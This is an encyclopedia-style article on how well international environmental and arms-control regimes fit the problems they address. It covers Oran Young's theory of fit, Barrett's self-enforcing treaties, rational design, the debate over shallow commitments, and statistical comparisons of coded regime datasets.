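# Problem-institution fit in international environmental and security regimes

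## What it means for an institution to fit a problem

Problem-institution fit is the idea that an international treaty's success depends on how well its methods suit the problem it addresses. It comes from research on environmental agreements, which have a very uneven record. Countries have drastically cut their output of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while the climate treaties have met repeated obstacles. The same issue arises in arms control. It also arises for artificial intelligence, because many proposals for international AI rules are modeled on the treaty bodies for nuclear or chemical materials.

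### The vocabulary

An international *regime* is the set of rules, procedures and bodies through which governments manage one issue, usually with a treaty at the centre. A town that wants to keep alcohol away from teenagers has a small-scale equivalent in its drinking-age law, its procedure for licensing shops and the board that can take a licence away. An *instrument* is whatever a regime uses to change behaviour. The town uses an identity check at the till, while a treaty might use a production cap, a trade licence, an equipment standard or an inspection.

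*Problem structure* means the features of a problem that exist before anyone writes a rule: who causes it, how many of them there are, what they gain and how visible they are. In the town, forty shops each make a little money from illegal sales over the counter, where anyone who walks in can see them. The *control point* is the object or activity the rule acts on, here the sale at the till. How much good the rule can do depends on its *coverage*, the share of the harm that passes through the control point. If most of the teenagers get their alcohol from their parents' cupboards, even perfect checks at every till will change little.

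A *host regime* is an existing treaty or agency that takes on a new problem. For example, when e-cigarettes appear, a town may give the job of regulating them to its alcohol board, which already knows the shops. The board can deal with e-cigarettes sold in the shops that sell beer, but it can do nothing about those that come by post.

Regimes also differ from organisations. Oran Young, the American political scientist who did most to develop the idea of fit, explains the difference in *Sugaring off* (2012), a summary of his life's work. A regime consists of rights, rules and decision-making procedures, while an organisation has offices, staff and a budget. The distinction matters whenever someone proposes to give a new problem to an existing body, since the proposal may mean using the body's legal powers or only its staff and their expertise.

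### Young's problem of fit

The phrase goes back to a late-1990s research programme on institutions and global environmental change, whose scientific committee Young chaired. Folke, Pritchard and colleagues (2007), in *The Problem of Fit Between Ecosystems and Institutions*, recall being invited in 1997 to write one of its three background papers. The fullest short statement is Young's lecture in Paris in June 2002, *Matching institutions and ecosystems* (Young, 2002). It began from an idea he thought nearly self-evident, that environmental regimes should fit the ecosystems they deal with. A regime for salmon or geese cannot succeed unless it includes every government with jurisdiction over the migration route. A regime for the climate, which can change abruptly, must be able to track changes and adjust its rules in time.

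Misfits between institutions and problems are common, and they often persist after everybody knows about them, even though people make institutions and could in principle design them to fit each problem. Young asked why and found several distinct causes.

Some misfits come from ordinary natural variation. A law that grants each user a fixed quantity of river water fails in a dry year, and Young noted that the Colorado and the Yellow River often ran dry before they reached the sea. He recommended granting shares of the annual flow instead. Systems that change suddenly are harder to fit, because institutions tend to change in small, regular steps. For these, he recommended regular scientific assessment and a quick way to amend the rules, such as the ozone treaty's procedure for speeding up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list without new ratification.

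Other misfits have human causes. In the nineteenth century, politicians in the western United States wanted enough settlers to qualify their territories for statehood, so they promoted systems of land ownership that did not suit the dry land and defended them with the doctrine that "rain follows the plow". Young suggested countering such special interests with rules that expire unless the parties renew them, though he could find few treaties that had them. Technology can also undo a good fit. Fishing rules in the North Atlantic worked well enough until large stern trawlers arrived that could stay at sea for long periods. When the governed activity changes in this way, the first requirement is monitoring, which at least shows that the rules are starting to fit less well.

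Governments often leave a known misfit alone because of what Young calls stickiness. One cause is free riding, because a better regime benefits everyone and each party therefore waits for the others to bring it about. Another is that existing rules create rights that people build their lives on. The price of a ranch in the American West includes permission to graze public land, so the rancher will fight any change to that permission. Remedies for stickiness also cause problems. Rules that are easy to amend are easy for special interests to manipulate, so some governments may prefer a rigid regime.

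This catalogue is persuasive, but it illustrates the argument without testing it. Ten years later Young generalized the claim, arguing that environmental regimes succeed to the extent that their main elements match the main features of their biophysical and social settings. He contrasted the Antarctic Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on in 1959, during the Cold War, with the many regional fisheries regimes that perform poorly among friendly states because they lack effective procedures for setting catch limits and securing compliance. But anyone who looks at a failed fishery can find a missing procedure and call it a misfit. If fit means only "whatever the successful regimes had", no failure could count against the theory. To test it fairly, researchers have to describe the fit before they look at the result, which requires a narrower definition of fit.

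### Boundaries, incentives and control points

Writers on the subject use "fit" for at least three relations. The oldest is the match between a regime and the boundaries of an ecosystem, as with the salmon and the geese. These boundaries can be in time as well as space. SARAS's *Scale mismatches* (2020) gives the example of oaks and elephants, which breed so slowly that they need consistent policies for far longer than a five- or six-year electoral term. Ekstrom and Young (2009) measured this kind of fit by identifying the parts and links of an ecosystem that no institution provides for.

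Much of the research on this kind of fit concerns local institutions. *Governance Arrangements That Fit Social‐Ecological Context Are Associated With Fishery Sustainability* (Nenadović, Giron and colleagues, 2026) uses records of fish landings in Mexico to compare arrangements ranging from cooperatives to individual owner-operators. Several arrangements were associated with sustainable fishing, but each only under particular social and ecological conditions. This supports the intuition that context matters, but the study shows only association, and Mexican cooperatives are very different from treaties among sovereign states.

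A second kind of fit is between a regime and its members' incentives. *Intergovernmental institutions*, a chapter on how states cooperate over the environment, says that negotiations are easier when the states that cause a problem also suffer from it. They are harder when an upstream state pollutes a river that a downstream state drinks from. Political scientists call a problem *malign* when the parties' incentives conflict, so that each gains by leaving the effort to others, and *benign* when they do not. A treaty fits the incentives if it gives the upstream state a reason to join and stay, such as a payment.

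Scholars disagree about how far malignity decides the outcome. Young thinks others exaggerate its effect, and that a regime built around the essential features of a problem can succeed even when the problem looks malign. Antarctica is again his example. But neither superpower may have had much to gain from fighting over the ice, in which case the problem was less malign than it looked and the treaty's design deserves less of the credit.

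The narrowest meaning of fit, and the main subject here, is the match between the instrument and the control point. A regime fits in this sense to the degree that its instruments act on what causes the problem, in a form the regime can observe and enforce. *Whither MEAs?*, a paper on multilateral environmental agreements, recommends first fitting institutions to the problem structure of an issue, then basing the organisation on those institutions. Explaining why the match should make a difference requires a separate argument about causal mechanisms.

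A case from the north-east Atlantic shows how this kind of fit can be absent when the other conditions look favourable. Trawlers that drag their nets along the bottom can destroy the cold-water coral reefs there. *Why is it hard to solve environmental problems?* (Young and Stokke, 2020) describes two international bodies with responsibilities in the area and largely the same member states. The OSPAR Commission, which protects the marine environment, knew most about choosing areas to protect, but its founding convention kept it out of fisheries management, so it could not restrict trawling. The power to do so on the high seas lay with the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission.

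Even this narrow sense of fit leaves room for disagreement about purpose. In *Nudging Evolution?*, the introduction to a collection of papers on fit, Farrell and Thiel (2013) insist that anyone who judges fit must first specify "to what end" and "for whom". A whaling quota may suit the aim of a steady supply of whale meat but not the aim of leaving whales alone. The difficulty is smaller with treaties, because the parties usually write down their purpose, but they may still have signed for different reasons.

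Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that problem structure influences both the design of a treaty and the outcomes by which scholars judge it. Easy problems may attract strong treaties, and they would also have improved more readily than hard ones without a treaty. This problem, called *endogeneity*, makes it hard to isolate the effect of good design.

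### Compliance, behaviour and the problem itself

Whether a treaty "works" depends on what one measures. The simplest measure is compliance, meaning whether the parties do what the text requires. Jon Hovi, who writes on the enforcement of treaties, notes that a number of scholars find compliance with international environmental agreements largely good. But states write their own obligations and can make them easy to meet. According to Young's Paris lecture, the international whaling regime regularly set quotas that were too high in its early years. A fleet could have kept within such a quota and still depleted the stock.

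Parties also sometimes solve a problem while breaching the treaty meant to address it. For example, a treaty might require each party to cut its emissions of a pollutant by 50 per cent when 30 per cent would be enough to save the lakes. If each party cuts its emissions by 40 per cent, they save the lakes even though all of them are in breach.

A more demanding measure is whether governments, firms or fishers act differently because the regime exists. The most demanding is whether the regime helped to solve the problem that led to its creation. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, Young's 2011 review of the field, cites a study of 37 cases by Miles and colleagues. Half of the regimes had changed behaviour, but only 35 per cent had played a significant role in solving the problem. One would expect this gap if some regimes act on behaviour that causes only part of the harm,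 but it could also have other causes, such as slow natural recovery or cuts that were too small.

Both of the harder measures require a comparison with a world that nobody can observe, the one without the treaty. Young's review gives a formula for it:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

Here E is effectiveness, AP the actual performance, NR the performance that would have occurred with no regime, and CO the *collective optimum*, the best result the parties could have reached together. If emissions fell by 40 per cent, would have fallen by 10 per cent anyway, and would have fallen by 70 per cent at the optimum, E is 30 divided by 60, or 0.5. Raising the estimate of NR to 30 per cent lowers E to 10 divided by 40, or 0.25, although the actual fall in emissions is the same. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of environmental treaties is about the value of NR. Some economists, for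 instance, have argued that key countries would have cut ozone-depleting chemicals and air pollutants voluntarily.

Poor fit cannot explain every failure on these measures. Young and Stokke distinguish treaties that are never put into practice, that lack the provisions needed to address the core of the problem, that start operating but gradually lose all influence, and that become obsolete because they cannot adapt as the problem changes. A mismatch between instrument and control point is most plausible as a cause of missing provisions and obsolescence. A treaty may never enter into force simply because too few governments wanted it.

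### Giving a new problem to an old body

Regimes can move beyond the problem they were created to address. Young's review lists as a general finding that some take on roles that were not on the agenda at their creation. This is attractive because a new treaty takes years to negotiate, while an existing body already has members, staff and procedures.

In the case of the coral reefs, the fisheries commission kept its powers and redrew its own closed areas on the high seas to follow the boundaries of the environmental commission's protected areas. This let it use the environmental commission's knowledge without a transfer of authority. Governments could instead have given the environmental commission power over fishing, but Young and Stokke think this could easily have backfired, because important member states might have refused to cede authority to a body whose priorities they could not predict.

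Young and Stokke also describe what happens when people ask too much of a specialised body, which they call institutional overload. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, some proposed boycotting meetings held in Russia by the Arctic Council, a forum for practical cooperation among the Arctic states. Norway considered whether to suspend its cooperation with Russia on fisheries inspection and on search and rescue. None of these arrangements had a way to act on the cause of the new problem, and Young and Stokke argue that the proposed steps would have damaged work that was going well without hurting Russia enough to make it reconsider.

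Whether a body built for one problem can handle a new one depends on where the new harm passes through something a regime could observe and restrict, whether the body's existing instruments reach that point, and, if they do not, whether its members would grant it new ones. A shared subject, such as the sea or the Arctic, is a poor guide to whether the body can handle the new problem.

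## Why matching the instrument to the problem should matter

No authority above governments can punish a state that breaks a treaty in the way a town can take away a shop's licence. The economist Scott Barrett starts from this fact in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). States join treaties voluntarily and can leave them after giving notice, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member must do better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating. This is harder to achieve for some problems than for others.

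### Coordination and collaboration

Some problems need hardly any enforcement. Two neighbouring countries choosing a railway gauge each want to match the other so that trains can cross the border. They may quarrel over whose gauge to adopt, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching. This is a *coordination* problem, and a published standard is usually enough to solve it.

In a *collaboration* problem, each country gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Suppose ten countries share a sea. Cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 million dollars a year and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1 million. If all ten cut, each comes out 6.5 million ahead. But a country that keeps polluting while the other nine cut gets 9 million, and a country that cuts alone loses 2.5 million. Whatever the others do, each country is 2.5 million better off if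 it doesn't cut. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. To solve it, the treaty has to change what a country gains by polluting, which requires someone to be able to see who pollutes, so publishing a standard won't be enough.

The political scientist Arild Underdal and his colleagues call coordination problems benign and collaboration problems malign. *Intergovernmental institutions*, which Underdal co-wrote, points out that capacity matters too. A poor country may want to protect an endangered species that attracts tourists but fail because it lacks money and trained officials. Threatening to punish the country would not address the cause of the failure, but paying for rangers might.

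In the sea example, every country both pollutes and suffers, so each can threaten to resume polluting if another does. A downstream state on a river cannot make that threat. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, argue that states tend to rely on reciprocity within a single issue when the harm runs both ways, and to link the issue to something else, such as a payment or a threat in another field, when it runs one way. For example, according to *Intergovernmental institutions*, the 1911 fur seal treaty worked because Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their hunt completely, after the negotiators had rejected a deal based on mutual restraint.

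### How many countries a treaty can hold

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled how much countries can cooperate without an outside enforcer. A simplified version uses the numbers from the shared sea and assumes that signatories always do what is best for them as a group. Three signatories would not cut, since each would pay 3.5 million for benefits of 3 million. Four would cut, and each would gain 0.5 million. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 0.5 million, so all four stay. With five members, any one of them could leave and get 4 million from the others' cuts, compared with 1.5 million as a member, so the treaty settles at four members.

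When four of the ten countries join the treaty, they produce 40 per cent of the net benefit of full cooperation. If a hundred countries share the sea and the other numbers stay the same, the treaty still has four members, but they produce only 4 per cent. Barrett, using more elaborate models, also concluded that such agreements can do little to improve on the non-cooperative outcome when many countries share a resource.

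Countries that deal with each other year after year can do better, because they can punish cheating later. In theory, sufficiently patient countries can sustain any feasible outcome this way. Barrett objects that real governments can renegotiate. Punishment usually hurts the countries that impose it, so after a violation they have a reason to let the matter drop. With three or more countries, there may be no treaty that sustains full cooperation. Larger penalties hurt the punishers more and are therefore less credible. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains, because those cases need stiff penalties.

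Some problems make it easier to punish countries that stay outside a treaty. If members restrict their own production of a harmful good, the industry may move to those countries, which economists call *leakage*. Members then have a selfish reason to restrict trade with outsiders, which makes their threat to do so believable. But customs officers also need something they can identify. For greenhouse gases, Barrett thought it virtually impossible to work out the emissions from making each traded good. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommended breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. Negotiators could then look for a suitable control point for each gas.

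### Rational design

Barrett's argument is mostly about membership and penalties, but treaties differ in many other ways. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, try to explain why. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve specific problems, so different problems should produce different designs. They conjecture, for instance, that states will restrict membership, link more issues and hand more tasks to a central body when the incentive to cheat is strong. They also expect states to centralize when many actors are involved or when states can't see what the others are doing. The International Coffee Organization, for example, collected importing countries' reports on exporters' shipments, so members didn't have to rely on what exporters said.

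These claims are called conjectures because they were not derived formally, and other scholars doubt how much the approach explains. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, grants that such explanations are intuitively very appealing but finds them "weak and incomplete" as an account of why informal bodies have become more prominent.

Rational design also creates a puzzle for the theory of fit, because if states always chose the right design, every treaty would fit its problem and fit could not explain why some treaties work better than others. Koremenos and colleagues accept, however, that states may misunderstand their circumstances, wrongly predict how others will respond or make other mistakes. States may also reject a design that fits the problem. Governments worry that international agencies will waste money and expand their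 authority, so they may keep an agency weak even when a stronger one would serve them better.

Sometimes governments correct a misfit by moving the problem to another institution. The countries that generate most patents took intellectual property rights to the World Trade Organization because it offered better enforcement, even though the World Intellectual Property Organization looked like the obvious place to deal with them.

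### Four questions about a control point

These theories are mainly about the incentives of governments. They bear on the choice of control point because a threat or a payment can only change behaviour if it is tied to something that the members can find and check. Four questions summarise what the literature implies for that choice:

1. How much of the harm passes through the control point?
2. How few actors hold it?
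3. How readily can others observe it?
4. Are there ways around it?

The list is a summary of this literature and not a test that any of these scholars proposed.

A rule can directly affect only the part of a problem it covers. Stricter limits or better inspections can improve results within that part, but they can't extend the rule's direct effect beyond it.

The number of actors depends on the harm as well as the source. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, sulphur from factories in the American Midwest causes acid rain in New England and eastern Canada, so the problem involves two countries, while greenhouse gases from the same factories affect the whole world. If firms count as the actors, the number is much larger in both cases.

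Governments can sometimes reduce the number of countries sharing a fishery by changing the law. Barrett describes how Iceland extended its claim over the surrounding fishery from three miles to four in 1930, to twelve in 1958, to fifty in 1972 and to two hundred in 1975. Once other countries recognised the claim, Iceland could keep foreign fleets out and manage the fishery better. Extending claims would do little for countries around a small sea where the fish spread evenly, because their fleets would still be catching from a shared stock.

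Reciprocity depends on observation. A government that can't tell whether its neighbour has cheated doesn't know when to retaliate. If it retaliates by mistake, the neighbour may take this for a fresh violation and respond in kind. *Intergovernmental institutions* contrasts point sources of pollution on land with diffuse ones, and says that governments find it easier to agree on the cause and the remedy where people can readily see both the harmful behaviour and who is responsible. Weapons research can be much harder to see. According to Koremenos and colleagues, some states may have no way of knowing whether others are keeping a promise not to pursue technologies for biological weapons.

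A rule can fail even when everyone bound by it complies, if there are ways around it. Under past international agreements on airline fares, an airline that could not offer a cheaper ticket could still compete by serving better food or fitting more comfortable seats, so an effective agreement had to restrict those as well. A rule can also be undermined by leakage, in which the harmful activity continues in a country that never accepted the rule.

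### An illustration: deterrence by inspection

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the number of sources affects enforcement. Suppose that a polluter gains *g* a year by cheating, that an inspection always detects cheating, and that a polluter who is caught pays a penalty *F*. If *p* is the probability that an inspector comes in a given year, cheating does not pay when

p × F > g

Suppose the inspectors can make 100 visits a year and choose the sources at random, without visiting any twice. If there are 200 sources, p is 0.5 and F must exceed 2g. If there are 10,000 sources, p is 0.01 and F must exceed 100g. For a factory that saves $50,000 a year by cheating, the necessary penalty rises from just over $100,000 to just over $5 million.

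A penalty of 5 million may bankrupt a small polluter, and its government may refuse to impose it. The inspectors could restore the old probability by making 5,000 visits a year instead of 100, but someone would have to fund the extra visits. If all 10,000 sources buy the polluting chemical from five factories, it might be cheaper to inspect the factories, since 100 inspections would cover each one 20 times a year. This only helps if the sources can't make the chemical themselves or buy it from someone else.

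The calculation leaves out the relationship between inspector and polluter. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, which compares strategies for policing firms, lists conditions that favour a cooperative approach. One is that firms value future dealings with the regulator more than a short-term gain from evasion, in which case a smaller penalty may be enough. In arms control, inspections have a further drawback, since they can reveal military secrets.

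Treaties bind governments, but the polluter is usually a firm. A treaty therefore needs some way to make governments enforce the rules at home. Koremenos and colleagues describe one in the 1998 OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, under which national courts punish firms that bribe and a central inspection system checks that each state polices its own firms.

### Is the argument circular?

*Whither MEAs?* concedes that researchers have no agreed framework for describing problem structure. An analyst can therefore reason in a circle, inferring from a treaty's success that it fit the problem and then using that fit to explain the success.

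The four questions reduce this danger because an analyst can answer them before knowing the outcome. When governments sign a treaty on an industrial chemical, the analyst can look up what share of the harm comes from the regulated uses, count the factories that make the chemical, find out whether a laboratory can detect it in a sample, and ask engineers about substitutes. Koremenos and colleagues similarly separate the number of actors, which is a feature of the problem, from membership, which the negotiators choose. Without that distinction, an analyst could mistake a treaty with few members for a treaty about a problem with few actors.

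Answers recorded in advance also produce predictions that can turn out wrong. The theory would be in doubt if a treaty regulated thousands of scattered, barely visible sources and still cut the harm sharply. It would also be in doubt if treaties with high coverage, few actors, easy observation and no way around them regularly failed even though their members wanted them to work. A defender of the theory could explain away any such failure by claiming that the members never cared, so evidence of what they wanted should also come from before the outcome, for example from their negotiating positions and the money they set aside.

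The analyst still has to judge which harm the treaty is meant to reduce, and whether to count states, firms or individual machines. Ways around a rule are especially hard to foresee, because polluters may only start looking for them once the rule makes the old practice expensive. Observability can also change, sometimes because the treaty itself requires its members to report. No agreed formula exists for combining the answers, so two careful people might disagree about whether high coverage makes up for a large number of sources. The best safeguard is for several people to score the same treaty separately, without knowing how it turned out.

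### Shallow commitments

Even a prediction made in advance can come true for a reason other than the one given. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give a rival explanation for treaties that appear to work. They were responding to what they call the managerial school, which included the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. This school found that states generally comply with treaties despite little enforcement. It attributed most violations to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and social or economic change, and preferred consultation and technical help to punishment.

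Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt the conclusions drawn from it, because governments may choose treaties that they can easily keep. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether cutting the music budget, and with it rehearsals, has done any damage. She finds no more mistakes in her own district than in one that kept its funding and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

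The paper therefore looks at a treaty's *depth*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In its model, two countries cut their tariffs from 100 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent reduction, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

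SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser, for example, was 20 per cent larger than announced. As trade commitments became deeper, governments also strengthened enforcement. Under the old trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, while under the World Trade Organization a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

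A convenient control point and a modest commitment may go together, which is a serious problem for the theory of fit. Governments may regulate factory chimneys because the owners were about to install filters anyway. The treaty would then cover few sources, with good observation and excellent compliance, but would have achieved very little.

In defense of environmental treaties, *Intergovernmental institutions* accepts that compliance is poor evidence of influence, but maintains that scholars have documented many cases in which states did less damage than they would have without the treaty. It also points out that states put considerable effort into negotiating treaties, which would be odd if the treaties had no effect. This second argument is weaker, because a government may also negotiate to please its voters.

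Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements have little enforcement. They discuss the START agreement, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 per cent, but hesitate to draw much from it because the Soviet Union's collapse makes it hard to say what would have happened otherwise. They also think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

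Barrett argues that both sides of the debate neglect participation. At worst, a member that cheats behaves as it would outside the treaty. If the other countries can credibly punish a state for staying out, they can also deter smaller violations by members, so compliance requires little additional enforcement. Countries may still avoid effort by setting everyone's obligations too low.

The theory of fit and the argument about shallow commitments can both be true. In the inspection example, a deeper commitment raises g, the gain from cheating, while a better control point raises p, the chance of getting caught. Governments that expect to catch few cheaters may not bother to negotiate a demanding rule. Koremenos and colleagues note that states choose some rules partly because those rules are easy to monitor and enforce. A shallow treaty may thus result from poor fit, though it may equally reflect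 a lack of interest in solving the problem. To tell these causes apart, researchers need cases in which governments demanded similar sacrifices through different control points.

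## Statistical comparisons across environmental regimes

When a treaty succeeds, it is usually hard to tell which of its features caused the success, because all of them were in place at the same time. Comparing many regimes can help if they are described in the same terms. Two research teams have done this for environmental regimes by turning case histories and expert judgements into numbers. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published the results of the Oslo-Seattle project in 2002, and Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published findings from the International Regimes Database in 2006. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young 2011) then analysed the two datasets side by side.

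### Two coded datasets

The Oslo-Seattle project covered 14 regimes, including two non-environmental ones, on satellite communication and nuclear non-proliferation. Since 14 cases are too few for statistical analysis, the team divided the regimes into components and into periods before and after major changes. This produced 44 cases, 37 of which the team could use to study effectiveness.

Researchers wrote a case study of each regime and then scored it. They rated malignity from 1 (mostly benign) to 4 (strongly malign), based on how the parties themselves saw the problem. They also scored uncertainty, meaning how poorly people understood the problem, and the regime's capacity to solve it, which included the institutional setting, the distribution of power, and the skill and energy of the key players. For effectiveness, they scored both the change in behaviour that the regime caused and how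 close the result came to the collective optimum.

The International Regimes Database is larger, with more than 200 variables and 23 regimes, which its designers split into 92 elements. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro 2013), which reuses the data, lists six elements for the European air pollution regime: two periods of its framework convention and four protocols on particular pollutants.

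Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently scored 80 of the 92 elements, and a single expert scored the other 12. The total of 172 sets of scores overstates the amount of evidence, because 80 elements have two sets each and elements of the same regime share much of their membership and history. Breitmeier and colleagues' regressions used between 55 and 89 observations from this database and between 26 and 37 from the Oslo-Seattle project.

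### Difficulty, knowledge and capacity

The Oslo-Seattle team expected regimes to do worse on malign problems, but malignity alone mattered less than they expected. In the joint analysis, the average correlation with behavioural change in the Oslo-Seattle cases was only −0.11 for malignity, compared with −0.36 for uncertainty. (A correlation of −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 is none. These figures hold one other factor constant at a time.) When a problem was both malign and poorly understood, however, regimes did much worse, both at changing behaviour and at approaching the collective optimum. This may be because a government that wants to avoid costly cuts can use doubts about the science as an excuse until the science is settled.

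Underdal reported that the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (a 95 per cent chance) in the best situation, when a high-capacity regime dealt with a fairly well-understood problem that was not malign. In the worst situation, when a low-capacity regime faced a malign and poorly understood problem, the odds were 1 to 8 (11 per cent).

Three conditions differ between these two situations, so the contrast can't show how much a better-designed regime would achieve on a given problem. In a small sample, a single case can also change such extreme odds considerably. If 19 of 20 cases succeed, the odds of success are 19 to 1, but they would fall to 9 to 1 if one of those successes had been a failure.

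Breitmeier and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in the larger database. Malignity was more strongly correlated with poor results there (−0.27 with compliance and −0.31 with improvement in the problem). But when they estimated the effects of several factors together, uncertainty was the main obstacle to compliance, and malignity had almost no effect of its own. Neither factor separately had a significant effect on improvement in the problem, but a score that combined the two did.

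All but one of the combinations of conditions that went with success in the Oslo-Seattle data included a good understanding of the problem, as did every one in the larger database. This is consistent with the theory of fit, since governments that don't know what causes a harm can't choose a control point that covers it. But knowledge could also help in other ways, for instance by persuading voters that the problem is real, and neither dataset separates these explanations.

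Of the regimes' own features, the depth and density of their rules stood out in the larger database. When Breitmeier and colleagues added this feature to their four basic factors (uncertainty, malignity, the decision rule and the distribution of power), a standard measure of how well the model explains compliance rose from 0.28 to 0.54. The same measure for improvement in the problem rose only from 0.05 to 0.18. The four basic factors alone correctly predicted whether a regime contributed to such an improvement in 63 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss.

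The link between deep rules and high compliance is weaker evidence than it seems against Downs and his colleagues, who argued that compliance is high because treaties ask for little. Breitmeier, Young and Zürn had concluded in 2006 that neither this argument nor the managerial school's could explain the pattern of compliance, but part of the link comes from how they measured compliance in the 2011 article. According to *The International Regimes Database*, a guide to the variables that accompanies the article, the compliance score multiplies how far members conformed by how far the regime caused them to conform. A shallow rule that governments would have obeyed anyway therefore gets a low score, however well they obey it.

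Regimes with legally binding rules contributed less to improving the problem than regimes with softer rules. A possible explanation is that governments become more reluctant to bind themselves as the rules become more demanding, but Breitmeier and colleagues found only weak support for this.

They also tested whether a version of the model could predict changes within a regime over time. It predicted improvements fairly well but missed every decline, possibly because it had no variable for changes in technology, such as the arrival of Young's stern trawlers.

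### How far to trust the scores

Expert scores have one advantage over official statistics, which is that someone who has studied a regime for years can at least make an informed judgement about what governments would have done without it. The scores are also reproducible to some extent. Breitmeier and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two datasets' malignity scores for regimes that appear in both.

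The two databases agreed less about the power of "pushers", the governments that lead the effort to create and implement a regime. Where the two teams' ratings differed, the larger database rated pushers as more powerful in about 70 per cent of cases. The databases also seemed at first to disagree about whether powerful pushers help or hurt. Breitmeier and colleagues partly reconciled them by showing that pushers' power mattered mainly for malign problems. In the larger database, that power had a correlation of 0.53 with compliance where the parties' interests were least compatible and −0.14 where they largely converged. But the pattern reversed when they measured malignity by the incentive to break the rules instead of the clash of interests, so the finding is a poor basis for designing a treaty.

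Castro found that pairs of expert coders sometimes disagreed about whether a treaty's text treated its members differently, most often when a country could be an importer in one transaction and an exporter in another. Castro settled these cases by going back to the treaty texts.

Hindsight is a more serious concern because the Oslo-Seattle team used the same case studies to score both the difficulty of a problem and the success of the regime. A researcher who knows that a regime failed may remember its problem as malign, which would create a correlation between malignity and failure even if malignity had no effect.

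The larger database has a related weakness. Half of its malignity score comes from experts' answers to whether there was an incentive to disobey the rules even after the regime was in place, a question in the coding instructions (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues, 1996, *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol*). Problem structure is supposed to exist before the rules do, but the incentive to disobey depends partly on what the rules require. The same fishery would look more benign under a generous quota than under a strict one.

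Small samples like these can reveal strong patterns, especially when a pattern appears in both datasets, as it does for knowledge. They are much less reliable for weaker effects or for combinations of three or four conditions, where only a handful of cases may remain. Breitmeier and colleagues treat results from few observations as clues for further research. The samples also include only problems for which governments created a regime, so they leave out the hardest cases.

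### Mitchell's case for comparing like with like

Better scoring would not remove the difficulties that Mitchell raised in 2006, when he gave four reasons why anyone who compares treaties must take problem structure seriously. The simplest is that a regime may do well only because its problem was easy. Problem structure can also change how well a design feature works. For example, joint environmental monitoring may contribute a lot to an agreement among industrialised states and much less to one among developing states.

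The nature of the problem also affects what counts as success. Governments may ban a harmful activity when affordable alternatives exist, but only slow its growth when they don't. Judged by the percentage fall in the activity, a treaty meant to slow growth would look like a failure even if it achieved everything its members intended.

Mitchell's main concern was endogeneity. He borrowed an example from Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss, who had compared the ozone treaty with the convention on trade in endangered species. A limited number of facilities make ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could trade illegally in wildlife. This helps explain why the wildlife convention was much harder to enforce. But the same difference influenced how governments designed the two treaties, including the enforcement provisions and the role of companies and campaign groups in monitoring.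 If the ozone treaty did better, an analyst can't easily tell whether its design or the small number of factories was responsible.

Mitchell considers it more reasonable to assume that governments facing similar problems have real but limited choices of treaty design than to assume that the problem dictates the design completely. Some realists, who think that international institutions have no influence of their own, come close to the second view. If it were correct, treaties with different designs would always address different problems, and researchers who held the problem constant would find no differences in design to study.

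He praised the Oslo-Seattle project but thought that its choice of cases made the difficulty worse. The team had chosen regimes with a wide range of problems to represent the field, but when problems and designs both vary, it is hard to know which explains the results. The single malignity score also merges several things, including the parties' incentives and the asymmetries among them, each of which would suggest a different design. A problem may also be more malign for some parties than for others. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, a review of articles from one journal, some researchers consider the ozone problem to have been benign for the European Community in particular.

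Mitchell's remedy is to compare treaties that address nearly the same problem. States have concluded more than 50 multilateral fisheries agreements since 1950, and eight of them manage tuna on the high seas. Two of the eight never entered into force, but governments have adopted many protocols, amendments and regulations under the other six, and researchers can study each one separately. A broadly similar international fleet catches the tuna and sells it on a world market, so the pressure to overfish should also be similar. Yet governments have tried quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed seasons or areas and limits on fishing effort, and made some of these rules binding and others voluntary.

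The researcher would still have to check for remaining differences, such as the number of fishing countries, the size of the vessels and how much scientists know about each stock. The researcher would also need a definition of success suited to fisheries. Under a good agreement, catches should first fall below the level expected without it, so that the stock can recover, and later rise above that level. Features that every agreement shares would remain untestable. If every tuna agreement has a scientific committee, for example, there is no agreement without one to compare.

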